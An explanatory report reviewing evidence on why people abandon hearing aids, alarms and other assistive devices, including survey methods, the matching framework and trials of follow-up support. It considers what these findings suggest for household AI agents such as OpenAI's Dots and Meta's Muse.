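# What the abandonment of assistive devices suggests for bringing AI agents into the home

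## Assistive devices, household AI agents, and how abandonment is counted

Assistive technology is any product that helps a person do something that disability, illness or age makes hard. The term covers wheelchairs, walking frames, hearing aids, talking colour detectors for blind people, and the alarms and sensors that councils and families put into older people's homes. People use a lot of this equipment for years, but they also stop using a lot of it, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the device itself, the few minutes of instruction that came with it, or a failure to consult the household. Others think that many of the people who stop have good reasons.

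The disagreement now applies to AI agents too. During 2026, large technology companies began to offer agents that read a person's email, book travel and pay bills. These agents are entering homes where several people live, often without anyone having discussed what the agents are for. The record of hearing aids and pendant alarms may help show how people in a household can adopt an agent, decide how far to trust it and later change their minds. The comparison may also mislead, because AI agents, unlike hearing aids, can spend people's money.

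### Devices in the home, and who decides on them

A man who can no longer follow the conversation at a family dinner might see an audiologist, who measures his hearing, picks a hearing aid and programs it to amplify the sounds he has lost. In Wales the National Health Service provides the aid free, although *Adoption, use and non-use of hearing aids* (Dillon, Day and colleagues, 2020) reports that 19% of owners there bought one privately instead. In other countries many people pay the whole price themselves. After the fitting, the wearer has to put the aid in every morning, look after it, and get used to hearing everyday sounds such as his own cutlery.

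Telecare means alarms, sensors and reminders in the home, linked to a carer or a monitoring centre. A common example is the pendant alarm. A woman who lives alone wears a button round her neck, and when she presses it, an operator speaks to her through a box in the hall. A daughter or a social worker often suggests the alarm after a fall, and the woman may never have asked for it herself. A technician plugs in the box, shows her the button and leaves. The council, a housing provider or her family pays, depending on where she lives.

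Telehealth equipment sends health readings from a patient's home to a clinic, such as a blood pressure cuff that sends its readings to a nurse. The clinic usually chooses the equipment and lends it to the patient, who does the daily work of using it.

The people who choose a device, pay for it and have to live with it are often different. Petrie, Carmien and Lewis (2018), in *Assistive Technology Abandonment*, add that people often need such devices without wanting them. They write that professionals have many frameworks for matching a device to a person, but in many cases the only evidence of a good match is that the person hasn't yet abandoned the device.

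### Household AI agents in late 2026

A household AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for people in a home, such as buying, booking, messaging or reminding. While a chatbot can draft an email to the plumber, an agent can also send it, read the reply and put the visit in the calendar. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse brought household agents to a mass market in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September for subscribers to its more expensive plans. On 2 December it extended them to people who pay $20 a month, and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its owner connects. It can reach more than 4,000 apps, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, and with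 permission it can also work directly on its owner's laptop. The December release let dots sign in to websites through a password manager, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*, and gave American subscribers on the $20 plan a wallet that completes purchases once they approve.

When nobody has given it a task, a dot looks for something useful to do, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Riley explains that the dot's connections to the owner's apps are read-only during this research, so it can look through them but cannot send a message or change anything. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. In one, a dot notices an unexpected increase in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it notices that the television the owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request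 when the owner agrees.

Riskier steps need a person's consent. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reported that at launch these included changing a password, permanently deleting data and installing software, and that owners could add their own rules about what a dot may do and when it must ask. An automatic review screens actions that could involve accounts or share information. Since December, a view has also let owners watch, stop or redirect what a dot is doing in the background. OpenAI still tells people to review consequential work, because dots "can still make mistakes".

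Meta had released Muse in the United States three weeks before Dots, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Muse reads email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates, and pays with its user's card. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) notes that it keeps working after the user closes the app and makes unprompted suggestions; one of Meta's promotional pictures shows it offering to order Halloween costumes. Users can also connect their bank accounts and have Muse pay bills, according to a Platformer report republished as *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026). A separate system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet. It distinguishes permission to read from permission to change things, lets low-risk tasks through, and requests approval before anything consequential.

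OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* sets the minimum age on personal plans at 18, and ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports the same limit for Muse. Each agent belongs to one person's account. By default, that person's partner, children and parents have no account with the agent, although it reads their names, appointments and messages in the account holder's inbox and calendar.

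A pendant alarm passes through a chain of people between the manufacturer and the wearer, while an agent may reach its user with nobody in between. Ortiz, who had been sceptical of such products, tapped a tab on her phone, and that was the entire set-up. The dot began to send her observations without her typing anything further, and she says they amazed her. Because set-up is so easy, an agent can be at work in a home before anyone there has discussed it.

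### Giving up, relying too much, and trusting about right

Abandonment means giving up a device after starting to use it. Non-use means not using a device one has, whether or not one ever started, so it includes abandonment. A woman who wore her alarm pendant for a month and then hung it on the bedroom door has abandoned it, while a neighbour who never took hers out of the box counts only as a non-user.

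People can stop using an assistive device without anything having gone wrong. Blind people used to carry dedicated gadgets that spoke the colour of a shirt, and many replaced them with a phone app. Petrie and colleagues call this a "good" type of abandonment, along with cases where the need itself has gone, but treat it as outside their subject. A survey that records only whether people still use the gadget will count all these cases as failures.

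The study of automation has a separate vocabulary. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley wrote about pilots and other operators who work alongside automatic systems. They distinguished misuse, or over-reliance, which is relying on a system where it is not reliable enough, from disuse, which is failing to rely on a system where it would have helped. Suppose a son stops phoning his mother every evening because she now has an alarm pendant. He is over-relying on it, because it works only if she is conscious and presses the button. If she leaves the pendant on its hook and then falls in the bathroom, her failure to wear it is an example of disuse.

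Unlike non-use, disuse therefore implies a judgement that the device could have helped the user. Someone who puts away a hearing aid that never could have helped them is a non-user, but their non-use does not count as disuse.

The word "misuse" can be confusing because it can mean relying on a machine too much, but telecare services often use it when a client presses the alarm to ask what day it is or to have somebody to talk to. "Unintended use" is a better name for the latter, meaning use for a purpose, or in a way, that the provider did not plan. It may be a nuisance to the monitoring centre but quite sensible from the client's point of view.

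John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), connected these patterns of reliance to trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Too much trust invites over-reliance, and too little invites disuse. A machine with many functions may therefore need different levels of trust for different tasks. Imagine an agent that gets 98 grocery orders in 100 right but handles only 60 insurance claims in 100 correctly. A family that trusts it "quite a lot" with both will waste time checking the groceries and will miss the botched claims. They need to trust it more with groceries and less with claims, and to revise both levels when an update changes what the agent can do.

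How people reach such a judgement depends partly on how they are introduced to the device. Onboarding is everything done to introduce a person to a device or agent, including follow-up. For the pendant, it may end when the technician leaves. In negotiated onboarding, the people affected decide together what the device or agent is for and what it may do, and they can revisit those decisions. A review point is an agreed date or event at which they do so, such as three months after installation or after a hospital stay. A household could use the rules that a subscriber can set for a dot in this way, but the onboarding is not negotiated if the account holder writes them alone.

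### Why published rates disagree

Finding out which kind of onboarding works requires a measure of failure, and the obvious one is the share of devices that people abandon. Published figures for hearing aids alone range from 1% to 78%.

The rates differ partly because researchers define failure differently. Suppose 100 people have hearing aids, and 50 wear them most of the time, 30 some of the time and 20 never. A researcher who counts only the people who never wear them reports a failure rate of 20%, while one who counts everyone who doesn't wear them most of the time reports 50%.

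Which of them is closer to the truth depends on the 30 who wear their hearing aids part of the time. Some may wear them for every difficult conversation and take them out to read, which should count as success. Others may make only an occasional, half-hearted attempt to use them. Dillon and colleagues, whose Welsh data supply these proportions, lean towards the pessimistic reading. They cite a 1999 study by Stuart Gatehouse in which half of wearers used their aids for less than 70% of the time they spent in situations they found difficult. They acknowledge that their survey cannot settle the question because it did not ask people why they wore their aids part of the time.

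The denominator matters as much. Suppose each of those 100 people also owns a walking stick and a pendant alarm and uses both. Counting a pair of hearing aids as one device, they own 300 devices, of which 20 are unused. Just under 7% of the devices are unused, but 20% of the people own one they never use. The often-quoted 29.3% that Phillips and Zhao reported in 1993 is a share of devices, so it can't be compared directly with a share of people.

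Dillon and colleagues collected 26 earlier results on hearing aids and found rates of complete non-use from 1%, in a Swiss survey of 8,707 people, to 57%, in a Welsh study of 116. The samples are too large for chance to be the main explanation for that range. Who runs the survey seems to matter a little. The median was 5% when the clinic that had supplied the aids ran it and 7% when an independent researcher did, perhaps because patients like to please their clinic. Time since fitting seems to matter more, with a median of 5% in surveys of recently fitted people and 12% in surveys where people could have had their aids for any length of time.

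People who do not wear their hearing aids are less likely to answer a questionnaire about them, so a low response rate makes non-use look less common than it is. Every study in the collection that found more than 20% non-use and reported its response rate had a response rate of at least 76%. In one Australian survey that found 2% non-use, a quarter of the people approached replied.

Whether a person bought the device or received it on prescription should also matter, but it is unclear which way. Someone who paid may feel obliged to keep using it, or may have bought it because a salesman raised their hopes. In the collected studies, the median was 9% where users paid and 6% where the aids were free. The 9% figure comes from only four surveys, with results from 1% to 29%, so it is very weak evidence. Dillon and colleagues warn more generally that the 26 studies differ in so many ways at once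 that none of the medians isolates the effect of any one difference.

Even within Wales, two studies of new users given free hearing aids found very different rates of non-use. In one, 7% never wore their aids, and in the other, 57% never did. In the second study, a screening programme had sought out people with hearing loss and encouraged them to try an aid, although they had taken no step towards getting one themselves. The clinic ran the first survey soon after fitting, which may account for some of the gap but is unlikely to account for all fifty points.

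Memory also distorts the reasons people give for abandoning a device. Petrie and colleagues point out that usually the only record is a narrative account, which somebody may write down long after the event. By then a person may sincerely say that the device was uncomfortable, having forgotten that it also needed a new battery in a week when she had flu. To collect reports sooner, they built a phone app that gives users of wheelchairs, walkers and artificial legs a two-minute questionnaire seven times a day at unpredictable times, and a second app for reporting problems as they occur. The paper describes only pilots. One difficulty was that phones in power-saving mode suppressed the questions or delivered them late.

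### The Welsh surveys and the 78% figure

The best figures for any single device probably come from Wales, where the government asked the same questions about hearing aids in its general household surveys from 2004 to 2018. Each survey reached between 10,000 and 16,000 adults. Dillon and colleagues found that, among people who had ever tried a hearing aid, the share who never wore one fell from 21% to 18% over that period, and the share who wore one most of the time rose from 47% to 52%.

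The design avoids several of the problems above. The surveys sampled households at random from the whole population, without involving any clinic, so they did not over-represent new patients. They asked only a handful of questions about hearing, alongside a hundred or more on other subjects, so people had no reason to skip the survey out of embarrassment about an unused hearing aid. About 60% of the adults approached took part, which is a modest rate, but wearing a hearing aid is unlikely to have affected who took part.

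Only 735 to 1,130 respondents in each survey had ever tried a hearing aid, and the percentages are based on them, not on the full 10,000 or more. With samples that small, chance alone can move a single year's result by two or three points, about the size of the whole improvement. The evidence for a real decline is the trend across all 14 surveys, which is statistically significant (a correlation of −0.64 with the year, p = 0.014). Dillon and colleagues suggest that better devices and continuing support may explain the decline, though trials of hearing aid support have so far produced very limited evidence that such support raises use. The surveys also left out care homes and relied on self-reports.

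The question's wording also makes the 18% a mixture of abandonment and other non-use, in unknown proportions. Respondents could say that they usually wore an aid most of the time, wore one some of the time, did not wear one but had tried one, or did not wear one. "Have tried one" covers someone who wore an aid for six years and stopped, someone who gave up after an afternoon, and someone who returned it to the clinic.

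Such figures can shift easily when the survey method changes. In 2016 the Welsh survey replaced its paper form with questions asked by an interviewer. The share of adults who reported difficulty with their hearing rose from 16% to 19% in a year, while the share who had tried a hearing aid hardly changed. Hearing is unlikely to have worsened that much in a year, so the new method probably explains the rise.

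The 78% figure looks very odd next to these results. Petrie and colleagues use it in the first line of their abstract, and again in their introduction, as evidence that abandonment is a serious problem, saying that studies have reported rates of "up to 78%" for hearing aids. They cite two older works for the figure rather than measuring it themselves: a 1999 conference paper by Martin and McCormack and the 1996 edition of Marcia Scherer's book *Living in the State of Stuck*. They give no country, sample size or definition of abandonment for it.

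The collection that Dillon and colleagues assembled includes five studies from the 1990s, when hearing aids were cruder, and their rates of non-use run from 2% to 29%. No rate in the collection, from any period, exceeds 57%, so the age of the 78% figure doesn't seem to explain it. A different denominator could produce a figure of about that size. In the 2018 Welsh survey, the number of people wearing aids was only 32% of the number who reported difficulty hearing, so by that measure about 68% of people with poor hearing were going without. Most of them had never tried an aid, however, so they had not abandoned one. Whether the 78% arose in this way is a guess. Until someone ties it to a sample and a question, it is not evidence about how often people give up hearing aids, and 18% to 20% for complete non-use is a much safer figure to reason from.

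Even that is not a great result, but it compares well with other things that health services provide. Dillon and colleagues cite a large survey in which 30% of people did not take medicines prescribed for common, treatable conditions, and a World Health Organization estimate that about half of patients with chronic illnesses do not keep to long-term treatment.

There are no surveys of household agents like the Welsh ones yet. The public numbers are the kind that companies announce. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half. In the Welsh surveys' terms, that is the number who have ever tried it. We don't know from this figure how many still use Muse, what they use it for, or whether they check its work. Use is also harder to define for a product that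 keeps working after its owner closes the app. Someone who has not opened Muse for two months might have abandoned it, or might be relying on it every day to pay the bills.

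## First view: people give up devices that do not suit them

The simplest explanation for abandonment is that the device did not suit the person. A wheelchair may be too wide for the bathroom door, or a hearing aid may amplify the clatter of a café along with the voice across the table. The owner tries the device for a while, finds that it does not do what she needs, and stops using it. People who hold this view think most devices are abandoned because they do not match the user and what she wants to do. They conclude that professionals should choose devices more carefully and give users a large say in the choice.

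### The 1993 survey

Phillips and Zhao (1993) surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities about how they had chosen and obtained their devices, how well the devices performed and whether they still used them. The respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and abandonment rates were highest during the first year and after five years of use.

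People were more likely to abandon a device if whoever selected it had not considered their opinion, if it had been easy to get, if it performed poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed.

Three of these fit the matching view easily. A therapist who doesn't ask will not find out that the client cooks standing up. A device that performs badly is a poor match for the task, whoever owns it. And when a user's needs change, a device that once suited them no longer does. The timing fits too, because a bad match tends to become obvious within months, while a good one can last for years before it fails. This reading of the timing is only an inference, however, and equipment wearing out would also produce a late peak in abandonment.

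The survey is more than thirty years old, and newer work has not really replaced it. *From abandonment to adoption* (a 2026 paper on technology for blind and partially sighted people) describes the foundational research as limited and outdated. It cites a 2018 study in which patients of a low-vision clinic had given up only 17% of their magnifiers, filters and similar aids after three months. But three months is only a quarter of the first year, so the patients may have given up more aids later.

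### Why an easily obtained device might be easier to give up

The link between easy procurement and higher abandonment is surprising, because most people would consider easier access to equipment an improvement for disabled people. The explanation below is conjecture.

When a device is easy to get, it may be that nobody has checked whether it suits the user. If a ward hands out walking frames on the day of discharge, no one has measured the patient's hallway or watched her try the frame on her own carpet. A slower process at least gives somebody the chance to notice that the frame won't fit.

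The difficulty of getting a device may also filter out people who never much wanted it. Someone who fills in three forms and waits six weeks probably has a use for it in mind. The Welsh screening programme may be evidence of this, because it offered hearing aids to people who had not sought help. Eight to 16 years later, researchers followed up the people fitted and found that 57% were not using their aids, although many may have stopped for other reasons over so long a period.

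These explanations have different implications. Suppose a service gives walking frames to 100 people on request, and 30 of them abandon the frames. The service then introduces an application form and a waiting list. Only 60 people persist, and 10 of those abandon their frames. The abandonment rate has fallen from 30% to 17%, but the number of people walking with a frame has also fallen, from 70 to 50. If filtering explains the finding, obstacles like these would lower the abandonment rate but leave more people without help. If the missing check explains it, the service should keep the frames easy to get and add a visit.

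### Needs that change

Petrie and colleagues report that, of the four factors, changed needs had the strongest association with abandonment. They distinguish permanent changes, such as the gradual loss of sight in macular degeneration, from temporary ones, such as a Parkinson's tremor that worsens until a doctor adjusts the medication. Other needs fluctuate from day to day. A person with dyslexia may spell much worse when tired, and so need more help from their software in the evening than in the morning.

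People might keep using a device through such changes if they can easily adjust it. Petrie and colleagues note that people often abandon devices whose settings are hard to alter. They also cite Marcia Scherer and Jan Galvin, who wrote in 1996 that a major cause of mismatch is the myth that a person's requirements need to be assessed only once. If that is right, even an excellent choice of device will suit its owner only for a time, and someone has to reassess the owner's needs.

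But "changed needs" covers getting better, which is no failure, as well as getting worse. The two can be hard to separate even with detailed interviews. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (2026) traced the device histories of ten people living at home after a stroke. Nine had used standing frames or supports during inpatient rehabilitation, and none used one after discharge. Some had recovered enough not to need it. Others found the equipment too expensive and bulky for a home, and one still needed it but could not get it. The records do not separate these reasons clearly enough to show how many of the nine would have stopped because of recovery alone. A survey that counted all nine under changed needs would make the matching view look stronger than it is.

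### How the matching process works

Scherer turned the idea into a procedure called Matching Person and Technology. According to *Minor Resistance* (2025), it is one of two dominant frameworks that researchers in accessibility and human–computer interaction use to explain the adoption of assistive devices. The other, the Technology Acceptance Model, explains adoption by how useful and easy to use people think a technology is, and whether they intend to use it. Scherer's model gives more weight to the person's circumstances and temperament.

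Sax and Scherer list eight steps in *Consequences Of Completing A Comprehensive At Selection Assessment*. A retired teacher with failing eyesight who wants to read her own post again would work through these steps with a rehabilitation counsellor roughly as follows.

1. They write down her goals, and where technology or a change to her surroundings might help.
2. They go over the supports she has used before. She owns a magnifier but keeps it in a drawer, because she needs both hands for the letter.
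3. They discuss her experience of technology in general. She likes her radio and dislikes anything with menus.
4. She fills in the main form, described below, and the counsellor fills in a professional version.
5. She tries the device they are considering.
6. They look for signs that she may not accept it or benefit from it.
7. They agree on ways to deal with those problems and draw up an action plan.
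8. The counsellor follows up.

The main form, the *Assistive Technology Device Predisposition Assessment*, has 66 items, according to a guide of the same name from Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago. The teacher describes herself in 54 of them. She rates nine functional abilities, such as sight and hearing, and twelve aspects of her quality of life, then answers 33 items about her mood, self-esteem, independence, motivation, and support from family and friends. In the last twelve items, she rates how much she expects to benefit from the device, and a total of 60 means she expects the maximum benefit. At follow-up, she rates how much she has benefited or, if she has stopped using the device, gives her reasons.

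The user answers first, and the counsellor then looks for disagreements. Suppose the counsellor thinks a desktop reading machine would be ideal, but the teacher gives it 25 out of 60. The counsellor should investigate the difference, and may learn that the teacher reads in her armchair and does not intend to move to a desk. They could then choose a portable reader or rearrange the room. If her doubts are about the controls, they could plan some training. Under the guidance, practitioners should put the plan in writing, because people carry out spoken plans less often.

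Asking the user directly matters because professionals are not very good at guessing the answers. In an early test of the form, 30 professionals and graduate students rated the same three potential users. They agreed closely on the items about the device and its use, but agreed little on the users' characteristics and incentive to use the device. In their 2002 description of the process, Scherer and Craddock say that all its measures examine the user's self-reported perspective.

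The main form alone takes 30 to 60 minutes to complete, and sometimes longer. In 2018, Sax and Scherer had students on a rehabilitation counselling course at San Diego State University use the process, each with one disabled person. One student spread the questionnaires over two appointments to avoid bombarding her client. Another learned that not all blind people like Braille. Most of the students said they would keep using the process, but Scherer had designed the forms, Sax had designed the course, and the project counted for 45% of their grade. The paper does not report whether the disabled people kept using the devices they chose.

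### Can anyone measure a match in advance?

The matching view risks being circular. If the only sign of a good match is that the person still uses the device, then "she abandoned it because it was a bad match" adds little to the fact that she abandoned it. Scherer's model makes this worse because it covers the device, the person and the surroundings, and almost any reason for stopping will belong to one of them. For the view to explain abandonment, practitioners have to measure the match first and then see who gives up the device.

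The form makes that possible, but the published evidence is limited. Among 91 people assessed in 2002, the average rating of how well the chosen device matched their needs three to four months later was 6.2 out of 10. Among 68 people assessed in 2004, it was 8.1. The Shirley Ryan AbilityLab guide, which Scherer helped to update in 2020, treats these ratings as preliminary support for the form's ability to predict a match. The averages can't show this because they don't reveal whether the people with poor scores at the start were the ones with poor matches later. There was also no comparison group that chose devices without the form. The guide adds that answers on the form distinguished better matches from worse ones at follow-up, which is the right kind of evidence, but it gives no figures for how well they did so.

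Researchers have also found that people who use technology answer the forms differently from people who don't. This finding gives the view less support if the non-users had already stopped using their devices when they filled in the forms, because a miserable month with a device may well lead someone to report low motivation to use it.

### What people complain about

People who own hearing aids but don't wear them mostly give the reasons the matching view would predict. In 2000 Sergei Kochkin published the reasons given by 348 such people in the United States. About 30% said the aid did them little good, 25% blamed background noise, and 19% mentioned fit and comfort. Only 3% mentioned stigma. Among 78 non-users in an Australian study by Hartley and colleagues (2010), 30% said the aid did not help, 28% said it was too noisy, and 28% said it was uncomfortable.

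Noise was also the most common reason given in the large Swiss survey by Bertoli and colleagues (2009). Of 1,086 people who wore their hearing aids only occasionally or never, 52% blamed noisy or disturbing situations, 24% saw no need for an aid, and 23% found that it brought little or no benefit. But only about 1% of all owners surveyed never wore their aids, so roughly nine in ten of the people giving these reasons still wore them sometimes. Noise is a real shortcoming of the device, but it probably led many of these people to take their aids out in places like restaurants rather than to abandon them.

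The way researchers ask can also affect the answers. Some gave people a fixed list of reasons, while others let them use their own words. Someone given a list may tick "uncomfortable" when she would otherwise have said she forgot. The categories are ambiguous too. An earmould can hurt because it is the wrong shape, which is a bad match, or because nobody showed the wearer how to put it in, which is poor instruction.

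*Patient and Carer-Related Facilitators and Barriers to the Adoption of Assistive Technologies* (Malden, McGill and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent review of evidence on alarms, sensors, telehealth and similar technology. It covers 95 studies, published from 2011 onwards, in which older people or their carers discussed barriers to using these devices. The most common barrier across all types of technology was difficulty of use, and people typically complained about complicated screens, fiddly buttons and small print. They also described false alarms and batteries that ran down too soon. Some wearers found their devices uncomfortable and "in the way".

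Several other barriers had less to do with how well the device worked. Privacy came up in 38 studies and cost in about a third. Many older people thought they were not yet old or frail enough to need the help, even when a professional or relative had recommended it.

Malden and colleagues rated most of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. Only five met every quality criterion, because the rest did not deal adequately with how the researchers might have influenced the people they interviewed. An older man may be reluctant to call a sensor useless if the interviewer helped install it. Malden and colleagues also counted studies, not people, so a barrier that appears in 38 studies could have come from one participant in each. Half of the ten barriers concern people's intention to use a device, so the review is better evidence about why people hesitate to start than about why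 they stop.

### Does consulting people keep devices in use?

There is little doubt that people put away devices that hurt or don't help. It is harder to establish whether consulting them beforehand prevents this, because the people professionals consult may differ from others in ways that also affect abandonment. They may be more assertive, or attend better clinics that also repair devices quickly. Memory alone could produce a link between not being consulted and abandoning a device, if people who gave up on one are more likely to remember that nobody listened to them.

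Borg, Larsson and colleagues (2012), in *User involvement in service delivery predicts outcomes of assistive technology use*, interviewed 136 hearing aid users and 149 wheelchair users in Bangladesh about whether staff had asked them what type of device they wanted, where they would use it and for what purpose. Users who had been asked at least one of these questions had higher odds of reporting little remaining difficulty with hearing or moving around than users who had been asked none. The odds were three times as high for hearing aid users and two and a half times as high for wheelchair users, after adjusting for differences in training, measurement and some personal characteristics.

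The same wheelchair users had only about a third the odds of being highly satisfied compared with people whom nobody had asked. Borg and colleagues suggest that the questions may have raised hopes that the available wheelchairs could not meet. The result is not robust, since it appeared only after statistical adjustment and was no longer significant when they compared people who had heard all three questions with everyone else. The suggestion is still worth taking seriously, because asking people what they want does little to improve the match between user and wheelchair if only one model is available.

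Physical fit made a clearer difference to satisfaction. Wheelchair users whom staff had measured had almost four times the odds of being highly satisfied. But neither asking nor measuring made a detectable difference to how long people used either device each day. The study included only current users, so it cannot show why others gave up their devices.

A Swedish study, *Assistive technology selection* (1997), came closer to an experiment. It compared the traditional routine with a programme that gave people with rheumatoid arthritis more say in choosing their devices. Participation and satisfaction rose under the programme, as did the number of devices prescribed and the cost. Use of devices rose only among women under 64, who also reported better quality of life. These benefits may be due to chance, since they appeared in only one subgroup. People with more devices may also use more of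 them without abandoning a smaller share.

No known trial has randomly assigned whether users had a say in choosing their devices and then counted how many gave them up, although there may be one among the many trials of hearing aids. *Effects of a caregiver-inclusive assistive technology intervention* (Mortenson, Demers and colleagues, 2018) reports the closest, a Canadian trial that randomised 90 pairs, each made up of a person aged 55 or over with limited mobility and a family carer. In 44 pairs, an occupational therapist worked with both people to decide which activities caused the most trouble, reviewed the help and devices they already had, and negotiated a plan with them. The other 46 pairs received usual care.

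People in the first group reported using 92.4% of the devices they received, compared with 72.1% under usual care. The matching view predicts a difference in this direction, and one this large would matter a great deal if it were real, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.153). The two groups also did not differ significantly in users' independence or carers' burden at any point up to 58 weeks.

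The trial was a weak test of consultation, because usual care already included much of it. In the usual-care group, 43% of carers attended the therapist's visits and another 43% knew what the therapist had recommended. Usual-care therapists probably knew what the trial was about, which may have led them to involve carers more than they otherwise would. The groups also differed in how often therapists visited, with an average of 4.3 visits to each home in the negotiated group and 2.8 under usual care. If the extra devices in use were not due to chance, the reason may have been a better choice at the start or more help afterwards.

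## Second view: people get too little preparation and follow-up

Even a well-chosen device can fail if nobody helps its owner get used to it. Suppose a woman gets her first hearing aids, a good model that the audiologist has set correctly. Two days later the left one is rubbing, her own voice booms, and running water is so loud that she takes both aids out to wash up. An audiologist could probably solve all three problems in one short visit, with a different ear tip and a change of settings. She doesn't know that, so she puts the aids in a drawer and tells her daughter they didn't suit her.

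She is right if the matching view is correct, but on the second view the aids suited her well enough and the clinic stopped helping too soon. People who hold this view want services to prepare users better, contact them soon after they get a device, and keep checking on them. Hearing aids provide the best test of this view, because researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of extra support for people who wear them.

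### The audiologists' case

Munro, Armitage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Protocol for a cluster randomised controlled trial comparing structured Follow-up And Monitoring* that people often stop wearing hearing aids because of easily fixed problems, such as discomfort in the ear, the sound of their own voice, or uncomfortable loudness. They say patients generally don't go back to the clinic on their own to get these fixed, so a clinic that waits for them to call will miss many of the people it could help.

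British clinics differ a lot in what they do after fitting a hearing aid. Munro and colleagues surveyed audiologists in the National Health Service (NHS) and found that some services did not always offer a follow-up appointment. When services did offer one, it took place six to 12 weeks after the fitting, and its content varied widely. More recently, guidance from the health authorities in England on letting patients initiate their own follow-up suggested that new hearing aid users did not need a routine appointment. If Munro and colleagues are right about how patients behave, that guidance will lead to more hearing aids going unused.

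Some people also leave the clinic without having learned the basics. In 2012, the hearing charity RNID ran information stands and maintenance sessions at one venue. Leverton, Oliver and colleagues report in *Hearing Aids, Research and Public Involvement* that about a quarter of the visitors did not know how to do things like clean their aids, change the tubes or even replace the battery. People who come to a maintenance session are more likely than most to need help, so the figure for all wearers is probably lower. But someone who can't change a battery will have a dead hearing aid within a week or two, however well it suits them. One NHS patient told RNID that "no one explained how to get used to wearing them".

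The case also depends on when people give up, because a phone call in the first week can only help people who are already struggling. The evidence on timing is mixed. Phillips and Zhao found that people abandoned devices most often in the first year, but that doesn't show whether the trouble began in the first week or the tenth month. In the surveys that Dillon and colleagues collected, non-use was less common among people recently fitted with hearing aids than among hearing aid owners in general. Many people may persevere for a few months and give up later, or they may put the aids away early and tell the clinic they still use them.

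### Expecting hearing to be restored

Leverton and colleagues add that many new users expected the aids to restore their hearing, when it was more realistic to hope for an improvement. A hearing aid makes sounds louder but can't repair a damaged inner ear, so voices in a crowded room may stay hard to follow even with the best device. A man who expects to hear as he did at thirty may conclude after one noisy dinner that his aids are faulty.

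An audiologist could correct this before the fitting by going through the places where he wants to hear better and telling him how much to expect in each. He might then keep wearing the aids at home, where they help, instead of judging them by the restaurant. But if she lowers his hopes too far, he may decide that the aids aren't worth the trouble of getting used to them. Asking people what they want can also raise their hopes, which is how Borg and colleagues explained why wheelchair users in Bangladesh were less satisfied when staff had consulted them.

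TACT and FAMOUS, two British trials described below, both begin with a conversation about the patient's goals that could serve this purpose. But they combine it with a lot of other help, so neither can show the effect of the conversation alone. It is plausible that realistic expectations keep people wearing their aids, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that many people are disappointed.

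The reasons people give for stopping can't settle the matter either. A complaint about background noise, like one about a painful earmould, fits both views, because an audiologist could have warned the wearer about the noise, switched on a setting for noisy places, and suggested sitting with his back to the wall. To find out whether such help makes a difference, researchers have to give it to some people and not others.

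### Thirty-seven trials of extra support

*Interventions to improve hearing aid use in adult auditory rehabilitation*, a 2016 review by Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in pooling medical evidence, covers 37 randomised trials with 4,129 people, most of them over 65. In 33 of the trials, researchers tried to help people manage their hearing loss and their aids with information, listening and conversation practice, or exercises to do at home. Most of these programmes also changed how people received the help, for example by adding appointments or following up by phone or email.

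The review found no evidence that any of this led people to wear their aids for more hours a day, whether in the first 12 weeks, during the rest of the first year, or after a year or more.

One programme did slightly raise the share of people who wore their aids at all. The researchers gave new users interactive videos about their aids after the fitting, and followed up 167 people over the short term. The share who wore their aids was 6% higher with the videos than without (risk ratio 1.06, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.12). If 80 people in 100 would wear their aids under usual care, about 85 would do so with the videos, though the data fit anything from no extra wearers to about ten more. The review covered so many programmes and outcomes that one result on the edge of statistical significance could easily be due to chance.

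Results were better for hearing handicap, the social and emotional trouble that hearing loss causes. Across 14 trials with 681 people, those who got both help with self-management and a change in how it was delivered reported less handicap within the first year. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, or about five points on a questionnaire where scores typically vary by 20. The confidence interval ran from almost nothing to half a standard deviation, and there was no significant effect after a year or more.

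So support may have helped some people without making them wear their hearing aids for longer. One possible reason is that the programmes also taught tactics that work with or without an aid, such as asking someone to face you when they speak. People in several trials reported using more of these tactics, at least at first. A programme that helps people this way can still count as a failure if the only measure is hours of use.

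### What "no evidence of an effect" means

Most of the trials in the Cochrane review were small and could have missed a real effect, so the review doesn't show that support is ineffective. Seven trials funded by the US Veterans Association supplied 1,297 of the participants. Of the other 30 trials, all but two had fewer than 100 participants.

A trial of that size can miss a real benefit because daily use varies widely between people. Munro and colleagues assume a standard deviation of 5.5 hours. Suppose a trial gives support to 50 people and usual care to another 50. Even if support does nothing, chance will often produce a gap of an hour between the groups. The confidence interval will extend about 2.2 hours either side of the observed difference. If support really adds an hour a day, such a trial will usually miss it, and researchers would need nearly 1,300 people to detect it reliably.

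Patients who advised Munro and colleagues said that an extra 60 to 90 minutes a day would be a meaningful increase. The trials in the Cochrane review therefore do not rule out a useful effect, but if the typical programme had a very large effect, pooling the trials should have revealed it.

Long-term effects are even less certain. Only six trials, with 287 people in total, followed anyone for a year or more. Cochrane rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, partly because many of the trials had flaws in how they were run or reported. The large trials also recruited only current or former members of the military, and other people may respond differently.

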